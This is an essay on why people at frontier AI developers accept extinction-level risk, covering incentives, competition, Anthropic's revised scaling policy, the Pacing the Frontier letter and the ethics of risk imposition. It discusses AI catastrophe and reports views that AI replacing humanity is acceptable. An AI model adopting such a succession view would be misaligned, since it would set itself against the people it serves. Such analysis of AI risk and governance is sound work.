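Many people who work at frontier AI developers seem to see danger in AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, including seven current and four former employees of frontier developers, about AI that can do AI research. In the interviews, held in August and September 2025, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the frontier researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities.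 So the people at the frontier took the more alarming scenario more seriously, and worked there anyway. But seven current employees is a tiny sample, 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part, and the interviews covered what people expected, not how much danger they would accept.

Resignations like Jacob Coxon's should further raise the average threshold among those who stay, since the most cautious people are presumably the most likely to leave. Money probably keeps some of them from leaving, and those who wait for their shares to vest continue building AI in the meantime. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, but according to Axios, other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably kept theirs.

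Other people join because they think the risk is high. If a company would take that risk without them, they may join to reduce it, which doesn't show an appetite for risk. Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, and warned that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation at the time.

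There may be many such people. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that roughly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, and 191 from Google, a much larger company. Dario Amodei, Evan Hubinger, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did Coxon, who resigned six weeks later.

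Worried staff seem to be concentrated at Anthropic, though it is also easier to sign such a letter when the chief executive has signed it. We can't tell from the letter how much risk any signer would accept. Someone who would accept a 30 percent risk might still want the government to be able to slow AI development, because having that option has few downsides.

### What builders stand to gain

People who build AI could be reckless with everyone's lives even though they would die too, because sharing the danger doesn't by itself give them the same interests as everyone else.

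Suppose a person values the rest of their life at 100 now, and successful AI would raise that to 110. If AI kills everyone, they get nothing. Going purely by their own interests, they could accept a risk of up to $1 - 100/110$, or about 9 percent. A builder faces the same death, but success would also bring them shares, promotion and fame, raising the value to 130. The builder could accept a risk of up to $1 - 100/130$, or about 23 percent. The two agree about the danger and have the same attitude to risk, but the builder's limit is higher because the builder gains more from success.

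The builder's personal loss also has a limit. Dying is equally bad for the builder whether AI kills only them or all eight billion people, so a builder who thought only of themselves would accept the same 23 percent risk in both cases. Few people are that selfish, but the more weight someone gives to their own prospects, the less other people's deaths affect the decision.

People who build AI also have more reason to take the risk because they receive salaries, money from share sales and fame before anybody knows how AI will turn out, and they can enjoy these for a while even if catastrophe follows. Extinction would remove the usual penalties for causing a disaster, such as lawsuits, prison and disgrace, because nobody would be left to impose them.

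In his paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom notes that some people may have their own reasons to hurry, such as "glory, profit, influence", and that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. He leaves both out of his calculations.

Profit probably matters more to new recruits than to the people in charge, because extra money brings diminishing returns. In Charles Jones's model with a gamma of 2, the well-being of somebody who spends $c$ times the American average works out at

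$$7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

The average American scores 6, and no amount of money takes anyone past 7. An engineer with average spending who could permanently multiply it by ten would go from 6 to 6.9. Leaving out discounting, that would justify a risk of up to 13 percent. For someone already spending ten times the average, even infinite wealth would justify only 1.4 percent. (Jones did not apply his model to AI staff; these figures just follow from the formula.)

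Company shares could explain why someone takes a job at an AI developer, but they hardly explain why a billionaire chief executive keeps working there. Glory and influence may still motivate someone that rich, who can badly want to be the first to build superintelligence. Nobody has measured how much either money or glory and influence matter at frontier developers, and a questionnaire might not help, because few people would admit to risking a global catastrophe to become famous.

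There is a little evidence that people in the AI industry see its interests more favourably than others do. Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey in which 25 percent of people working in the industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the UK public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, so knowing the technology doesn't explain the gap. But the gap is only 5 points and concerns the use of data, not danger, and people who already held that view may have been more willing to join the industry.

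### Hopes for the future

Some AI developers hope for very long lives. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI-driven medicine might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. In Jones's model, a person who expects to live that long has a much better reason to accept catastrophic risk than one who expects only faster economic growth.

Many people don't want a much longer life. When Pew asked Americans in 2013 whether they would have medical treatment to slow ageing and live to at least 120, 56 percent said no and 38 percent said yes. The poll is old, and some of those who said no were probably imagining decades of frailty. But someone who wants to live to 150 could reasonably accept a gamble on AI that people without that wish would refuse. It is unclear whether the wish is more common at frontier developers.

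Builders don't obviously have a selfish reason to hurry, though. On Bostrom's analysis, the people with most to gain from an early launch are old, sick or poor, and most AI engineers are none of these. A healthy 30-year-old engineer would very probably still be alive to benefit from a safer launch in fifteen years. If that engineer wants to launch sooner, impatience, ambition or concern for people who are dying now would explain it better than a wish to live longer.

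A few prominent figures hold a more radical view, that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and used to work at DeepMind, said in a 2023 talk that AI systems "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession" (quoted in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023). According to the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued with Elon Musk at a party that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Tegmark quotes only that word and paraphrases the rest of Page's argument.

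Someone who agrees with Sutton could think AI has an even chance of displacing humanity without thinking catastrophe is that likely, because they don't count displacement as a loss, though most people would consider it the worst one possible. They needn't have an unusual appetite for risk, and might fear nuclear war as much as anyone.

No survey has shown how many staff at frontier AI companies think this way. Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Amodei all treat human extinction as something to prevent, so this view can't explain why they keep working on AI. But even if very few people held it, it would matter if one of them controlled a company.

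### Confidence in their own ability

Häggström suggests that part of the explanation is "a kind of macho 'we can handle it' company culture", in which staff assume they will solve alignment in time. He says supporting quotes are easy to find but gives none. Amodei's belief that the right choices would make the risk "very small" is fairly close to an example. But any such culture is not universal, since Hubinger, a safety lead, has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

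How the companies began is better evidence. According to Häggström, DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI didn't trust OpenAI. Each new group must have thought the world would be safer with them in the race, and they can't all have been right about being the safest. Coxon told Axios that what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China can help justify pushing ahead.

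This kind of confidence lowers a person's estimate of the risk without changing how much risk they would accept. A founder might put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent if a rival leads and 5 percent if their own company does. An outsider who thinks the company is no safer than its rivals would see the founder's decision to go ahead as a willingness to accept a 25 percent risk.

Founders in general tend to be confident. In a 1988 study of nearly 3,000 American entrepreneurs, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg found that 81 percent put their chances of success at seven in ten or better, and a third thought they were certain to succeed. They gave other businesses like their own lower odds. Selection again explains some of this confidence. If a hundred equally able teams guess how likely they are to succeed, the ones that guess highest are the most likely to start a company, so founders as a group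 will be too optimistic even if the average guess across all hundred is accurate. The unilateralist's curse works in much the same way.

Founders also seem to like risk more. *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members* (Kerr, Kerr and Dalton, 2019) analysed a 2017 survey of 999 people working in shared offices for startups and other innovative firms in the Boston area and St. Louis. Respondents said how much they enjoyed taking risks in general and with money, and chose between a $5 gift card and a lottery ticket for a $2,000 one. The table gives each group's risk tolerance relative to employees who had never filed for a patent, adjusted for age, gender, education and other differences.

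| Group | Extra risk tolerance |
|---|---|
| Founders | 22–41% |
| Chief executives and other leaders who were not founders | 13–24% |
| Employees who had filed for a patent | 5–16% |

The founders were also more confident than ordinary employees in their ability to complete tasks, though the survey didn't measure whether that confidence was justified.

Founders still run several frontier developers, so the pattern may well apply to the people who make the decisions there. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because people will evidently take a bad bet for fun when only $5 is at stake. The lottery ticket was worth only $2 on average, less than the gift card, yet 59 percent of the people who rated themselves lower for risk-taking chose it, against 71 percent of those who rated themselves highest. Kerr and colleagues also point out that starting a company might make people more tolerant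 of risk, rather than the reverse.

### Gender and attitudes to risk

Women make up fewer than one in four AI professionals worldwide, according to Euronews (2026). Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) cites a count in which women hold less than a fifth of senior leadership roles across the technology sector. The shares at frontier AI developers may be different. But if they are similar, and men are more willing to take risks, that alone would give these companies a greater appetite for risk than the public.

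Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues tested the connection in a survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians. They asked whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, on a scale up to ten. Men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87, NDTV reports. The researchers also had people choose between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000. They concluded that women's greater aversion to risk was one main reason for the gap between men and women, along with women's greater exposure to harms such as losing a job.

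An experiment in the same survey separated risk appetite from beliefs about risk better than most polls can, because it told respondents the odds. They read about a company adopting generative AI, with a stated probability that its workforce would gain overall. Men and women supported the plan about equally when the gain was certain, but women's support fell more sharply as the gain became less likely (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). This is evidence that men and women differ in risk appetite, but it concerns jobs at one company, and the answers date from November 2023 (Caltech).

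The difference between men and women may not carry over to larger dangers. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compares how often men and women with various worries about AI use generative AI. Among those concerned about its effect on mental health, 24 percent of men and 12 percent of women were frequent users, so the same worry seems to put men off less. Among those concerned about the loss of human agency, the listed worry closest to an AI catastrophe, 11.0 percent of men and 10.5 percent of women were frequent users. However, using a chatbot while worrying about human agency is very different from building an AI system that might end human agency.

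Gender explains little of the gap in optimism between AI experts and the public. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years. eWeek reports that 63 percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts thought so, compared with 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women in the public. Even a public made up entirely of men would therefore have been far less optimistic than the experts, and female experts were considerably more optimistic than men in the public. The question was about AI's general effects, not extinction, so the pattern may not hold for views on extinction risk.

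## How competition lets the most willing developer decide

A frontier developer that decides AI has become too dangerous can stop only its own work. If one company can build a catastrophic system by itself, the company most willing to build it decides for everyone whether it gets built.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the episode to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several parties can act alone, so the one most inclined to act decides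 for all.

Suppose $N$ developers are each deciding whether to build a system that is in fact too dangerous, and each has a probability $p$ of judging the risk worth taking. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build the system, the chance that at least one builds it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 percent. The system would probably get built even though each developer would decide correctly four times out of five. With ten developers, the chance would be 89 percent.

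This model doesn't assume that anyone is selfish or biased. Each estimate is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but only the most optimistic one affects the outcome. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason.

Real developers don't judge independently, since they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance would stay at 20 percent, so for companies like these it is presumably between 20 and 67 percent.

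Bostrom and colleagues assume that the parties want the same thing and differ only in their errors of judgment. AI developers may also differ in how much risk they would accept. Suppose five companies agree that the risk is 10 percent, but the highest risks they would accept are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 15 percent. Four refuse to build and the fifth goes ahead, so everyone faces a risk that only one company finds acceptable. Sharing evidence wouldn't help, because the companies already agree on the size of the risk.

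The same arithmetic makes a voluntary pause fragile. If each of five developers has an 80 percent chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all of them do is only 33 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the effect. One way is to vote. A majority of the five developers in the first example would approve the dangerous system only if at least three misjudged it, and the chance of that is about 6 percent. American microbiologists made a collective decision of this kind in 1974, when they agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

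A vote among AI developers would be less reassuring. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a technology is a bad idea tend not to acquire the means to build it, so a vote limited to those who can build it leaves out many of the people most likely to oppose it. They also raise the possibility of giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

An obvious objection is that people who acted alone have done the world a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, a point that the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may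 have suppressed independent action so heavily that encouraging it did some good. The historical record is an especially poor guide to extinction, because nobody would be left to record the failure.

### The argument from a less careful rival

Developers most often defend their work by saying that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the technology anyway. Coxon and Marks described this reasoning at Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

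Joseph Carlsmith made an unusually frank version of the argument when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in causing that. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify anyone building superintelligence, including Anthropic, and that the only viable justifications depend on the possibility that somebody else will build it instead. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it.

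The strongest version of the argument requires only that humanity is safer with the careful company in the race than without it, even if the total risk is unacceptable. A careful company could make humanity safer by reaching superintelligence first and building it more safely, or by improving what its rivals do. Carlsmith mentions publishing alignment research, demonstrating alarming behaviour in models and pressing for regulation. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things when they would seriously damage its business.

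### Testing it with numbers

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a one-third chance of winning the race, in which case the risk is 10 percent. Otherwise a rival wins, at a risk of $r$. The total risk with the careful company in the race is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 10\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times r$$

If the rivals are no more reckless than before, $r$ is still 20 percent and the total falls to 16.7 percent. But a strong new competitor gives them less time for safety work. If that raises their risk to 24 percent, the total is 19.3 percent, and joining helps slightly. If it raises their risk to 26 percent, the total is 20.7 percent, and everybody would have been safer if the careful company had stayed out.

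The break-even point in this example is 25 percent, but it changes a lot if the company is less likely to win or less careful than it believes.

| Chance that the careful company wins | Risk if it wins | Rivals' risk at which joining stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 10% | 30% |
| One in three | 10% | 25% |
| One in three | 18% | 21% |
| One in ten | 10% | 21.1% |

A company with a one in ten chance of winning does harm if its presence raises its rivals' risk by much more than one percentage point. The same is true of a company that is more likely to win but only slightly more careful than its rivals.

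The careful company might also make its rivals safer. If they copied its precautions and their risk fell to 18 percent, the total would be 15.3 percent. There is some evidence of copying. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI. But Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up AI. Nobody has measured how much safety the rivals gained by copying or lost by hurrying, so nobody knows whether $r$, on which the defence depends, should be 18, 24 or 26 percent.

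It also depends on what would happen without the company. Carlsmith notes that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should ask what its staff would be doing instead. Some might be making other developers more careful or more capable.

The argument also assumes that the winner could make everyone else's systems safe or stop others from building them, which is a lot of power for even a careful private company to have. Without that power, winning wouldn't protect people from the companies that come later. If the careful company builds superintelligence first at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a rival then builds its own at an independent 20 percent risk, the overall chance of catastrophe is 28 percent, compared with 20 percent if the rival had been alone.

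### When every company makes the same argument

Each developer can say that its rivals are less careful and use their progress as a reason to hurry. Even a company that is right about its rivals may be helping to create the race it uses as an excuse.

People often compare this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks this comparison may make the situation look more hopeless than it is. He imagines your country and another racing to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush. If it is going slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50, and you would accept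 that only if you wanted very badly to win. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

The choice then depends on how likely the other side is to hold back. Call that probability $s$, and suppose that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first, which makes the risk 55 percent. Going purely by the risk of extinction, holding back is safer if

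$$10s + 60(1-s) < 50s + 55(1-s), \quad\text{so}\quad s > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

With Carlsmith's numbers, an 11 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make holding back look safer than rushing. The calculation is not his, and it ignores any preference about who controls the world afterwards. If several rivals could win, the 11 percent must be the chance that all of them hold back. With five rivals who each independently have a 60 percent chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is only 8 percent, so rushing looks safer again.

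Some rivals may never hold back. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, rejects the prisoner's dilemma comparison because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Carlsmith agrees that some developers plan to charge ahead regardless, and that a good example won't change their behaviour. He adds that where cooperation is still possible, assuming the worst of a rival can be self-fulfilling. Both men work at Anthropic and were giving their own views.

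The rival argument may be true of one company and false of another, so the fact that every company can make it doesn't refute it. But that fact does make a company's belief in its own carefulness weak evidence, particularly when its competitors' founders believed the same about themselves.

Even a company that makes the world safer may lack the right to impose the danger that remains. If a sober passenger takes the wheel from a drunk driver, the other passengers are better off and can hardly object to the change, but they can still ask the new driver to pull over. A defender of the AI companies would reply that pulling over doesn't help when other drunk drivers are heading for the same passengers. That reply is fair if stopping would leave people in more danger. But it justifies the company only while its reckless rivals can't be stopped, and it gives the company a strong reason to help stop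 them.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk "on every living human", and that he supports efforts to prevent that. He also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic adopted the rival argument as company policy on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels", and to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

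The promise always included an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened the exception to cover any rival on track to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was easy to overlook in both versions, and many people thought the promise was binding.

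Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models.

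Anthropic (2026) attributed the change not only to competition but also to a political climate hostile to regulation, the difficulty of telling when a model has become dangerous, and safeguards that one company may be unable to build alone. The research organisation RAND describes the strictest level of security in its study, meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

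Karnofsky uses an example from Anthropic to show how hard it is to judge danger. In May 2025 the company activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused alone during such a period would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and mostly help its competitors. He also says the old rule distorted Anthropic's judgment, because declaring a model dangerous could have forced a ruinous pause. This created enormous pressure to find that the model wasn't dangerous, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

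Anthropic kept some restraints. It said it would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, for as long as it kept a significant lead. It would also delay to match its competitors if they could all make strong arguments that they had contained the risk of catastrophe. If it wants to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report explaining why, a decision normally made by the chief executive and one other officer.

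These conditions are narrow. The first applies only to a company well ahead of everyone else, and Carlsmith notes that a lead gives a company time for safety work only until competitors catch up. The second requires strong evidence about competitors' safeguards, which Karnofsky says is very hard to get. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race among companies with patchy safeguards.

Many critics saw a broken promise. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another complained that hardly anybody was mentioning the fortunes that Dario Amodei and, through marriage, Karnofsky stood to make when Anthropic went public. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports the natural follow-up question of why anyone else should make this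 commitment if Anthropic can't.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise. But he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which he helped devise in 2023. He hoped they would push companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to build on.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have shown the world something that a published report can't. They also argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would abandon when the time came.

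Their preference is reasonable, but the honesty has a drawback. Even a promise that a company might break is embarrassing to break, and it gives rivals some reason to expect restraint. In a stag hunt, that expectation helps make cooperation possible. If Karnofsky is right that some rivals would exploit any pause, the old promise did little to restrain them, but it may have influenced undecided companies.

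### Pacing the Frontier

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Workers from across the industry followed on 28 July with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) also lists signatories from Meta,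 Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral.

Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, and he had talked with the White House about building the tools.

The request is for the means to slow down, in case that becomes necessary. It doesn't call for a slowdown now or commit any company to one. It also doesn't set a level of risk at which governments should use those means, which probably helped it attract so many signatures.

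The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints that quickly followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. This criticism fits the signatories as a group better than any one company, which can stop only its own work. The signatories included leaders of several of the biggest developers, who could at least have said publicly that they would stop if the others did. They would have given up little by offering this if the others refused, though the companies would have needed a way to check compliance and might have needed to avoid breaking competition law.

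### What racing shows about appetite

A company in a race may take a risk that it wouldn't take if all the companies could stop together. Karnofsky writes that he wouldn't want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. Carlsmith goes further, saying that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He works at a frontier developer and puts the risk at 10% or more, but his statement suggests that he has little appetite for it.

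Both men said what they would prefer, but neither controls Anthropic. The conditions in Anthropic's policy are better evidence about the company because they describe what it would do if competition eased. They suggest that Anthropic would then want a strong argument that it had contained the risk, though it has not said how small the remaining risk would have to be.

Competition can also hide differences in how much risk companies are willing to accept. Take again the five developers who agree that the risk is 10 percent, with thresholds of 1, 2, 5, 8 and 15 percent. Once the fifth starts building, each of the others can reason that the world would be safer with a more careful company in the race, and all five end up building. An observer might conclude that all of them think a 10 percent risk is worth taking, when only one does. An enforceable agreement to stop together, perhaps through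 laws that slow every developer at once, would reveal the difference, because the four cautious companies should welcome it and the fifth would not.

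## When a risk may be imposed on people who have not agreed to it

While the four cautious companies wait for an agreement to stop, they expose everyone to a danger that hardly anyone outside the industry has accepted. That alone doesn't show they are doing wrong, because people endanger each other all the time without asking. Anyone who drives through a town runs a small risk of killing a stranger. Häggström thinks even crossing a street carries a tiny risk of setting off a global catastrophe, and cites the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War.

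A theory of risk imposition has to permit driving but forbid playing Russian roulette with other people's lives. If people had a right against every risk that others create, nobody would be allowed to drive, or perhaps even to leave the house. But if people had no right against risk at all, a man could load one bullet into a revolver, spin the cylinder and pull the trigger at a passer-by, who would have grounds to complain only if the gun fired.

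One obvious way to decide which risks may be imposed without consent is to allow any risk below some limit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) doubted that believers in natural rights, which people have whatever the law says, could find a principled place for the limit. In that tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities should be. The usefulness of the activity also matters. Trains can endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, but societies allow only the trains, because they are useful.

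Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that the usual proposals treat a risk of death as negligible if it is below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that hardly any set the limit above 1 in 10,000. A 10 percent risk is a thousand times as large as 1 in 10,000. Developers who believe they are running such a risk can't excuse it as negligible, as a driver can excuse the risk of driving, so they need some other justification.

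Suppose an AI project has a 10 percent risk of causing human extinction but would greatly benefit everyone if it succeeded. Its builders might argue that people have agreed to the risk, that the benefits compensate them for it, that nobody could reasonably object, or that the project is part of a fair exchange.

### Agreement from everyone

If nobody may endanger another person without permission, the residents of a town can each veto the others' driving and coal fires. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates".

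Doctors can ask for consent without letting one person decide for everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the requirement as giving one non-expert, the patient, a veto. A patient who refuses a treatment leaves every other patient free to accept it, whereas a person who vetoed an AI project would be deciding for eight billion others.

Weakening the veto would let large projects go ahead, but some people would face risks they had refused. Häggström quotes Hansson's objection that anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and so shouldn't be called informed consent.

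If each person could veto a project for everyone, somebody would almost certainly veto the one with a 10 percent risk. Such a veto would also stop a project with a one in a billion risk, and most power stations. The result depends entirely on giving each person a veto, so we can't use it to judge whether 10 percent is too much.

The nearest precedent is probably geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* considers three kinds of consent to it, including explicit consent, the kind a patient gives. Nobody could obtain explicit consent from every person on Earth, let alone from future generations. Nobody could properly inform people about dangers that scientists don't yet understand, and agreement is hardly voluntary when people can't opt out. All these problems apply equally to superintelligence.

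Implied consent is the inference that people who tolerate one technology might tolerate another that is equally dangerous. Wong objects that this gives the decision to whichever experts judge the two dangers to be alike. For AI, those experts would have little to compare it with, because people don't routinely accept anything with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Using a chatbot also doesn't show that someone would risk extinction for a better one.

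Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were rational and knew nothing that would bias them. But Hansson points out that philosophers have never agreed on how such people would choose when the outcome is uncertain. They might well accept the 10 percent project if they tried to maximise their life expectancy, but they would refuse it if they tried to make the worst possible outcome as good as it could be. The answer therefore depends on the attitude to risk that the theorist gives these imaginary people.

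Wong concludes that the kind of consent people demand depends on their political ideals. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will tend to want explicit consent, while supporters of representative government may be satisfied if people would endorse the institutions that decide. He mentions consent by a group only briefly, as a controversial idea that needs more work.

Defenders of collective consent have suggested keeping a veto for some cases and, in the rest, giving people more say the more they have at stake. Extinction threatens everyone's life, so this would come close to giving everyone an equal vote. People would have a say in a decision they can't escape, but the decision wouldn't require each person's permission.

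### Compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers whether people may do things to others without permission if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off in the victim's own view. In his example, someone might think a neighbour who broke an arm and collected $2,000 was lucky. The same person would probably spend a month in dread if a stranger said, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised $2,000 if it happened. Paying only the people with broken arms would leave out everyone else who had been afraid.

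Nozick also worries that compensation paid afterward may be unfairly low. If the victim gets just enough to break even, the person who imposed the harm keeps all the gains from the deal. Nozick thinks the best way to find out what price the two would have agreed on is to let them negotiate beforehand.

Someone who imposes a risk could compensate only the people it harms, or everyone it endangers. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Nozick writes that a rule permitting injuries only with compensation in effect forbids any injury that nobody can compensate. Under such a rule, AI developers would therefore have to pay everyone in advance.

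AI developers couldn't afford to compensate everyone for the risk. At Charles Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of an American's life, 40 years would be worth $10 million, and compensation for a 10 percent chance of losing them would be about $1 million. If Anthropic gave away the whole of the $2 trillion valuation at which it hoped to sell shares, each person on Earth would get $250. People in poorer countries might accept less than $1 million, but hardly as little as $250.

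A developer could answer that AI is the compensation, because everyone gets a 90 percent chance of better medicine and greater wealth. That may be ample for someone who would gladly take the gamble. But Nozick's standard requires that people be no worse off in their own view, and someone who would refuse the gamble for any reward would be worse off. Compensation therefore permits the project only if every person values the prospect at least as much as what they have now. If the developer decides what the prospect is worth to each person, the standard is much easier to meet but no longer protects the people who disagree.

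### Justification to each person

Contractualism doesn't require that anyone actually agree. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, a contractualist compares the strongest individual objection to allowing the act with the strongest individual objection to forbidding it. Small objections from many people don't add up to outweigh one person's large objection.

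Applying this to risks raises the problem of when to judge the objections. If planes fly over a country for long enough, one will almost certainly fall on somebody. Before anyone knows who that will be, each resident can object only to a tiny risk, and may think cheap flights are worth it. After the crash, the victim's objection is far stronger than any passenger's interest in a quick journey. Contractualists who judge by the outcome therefore seem forced to ban flying.

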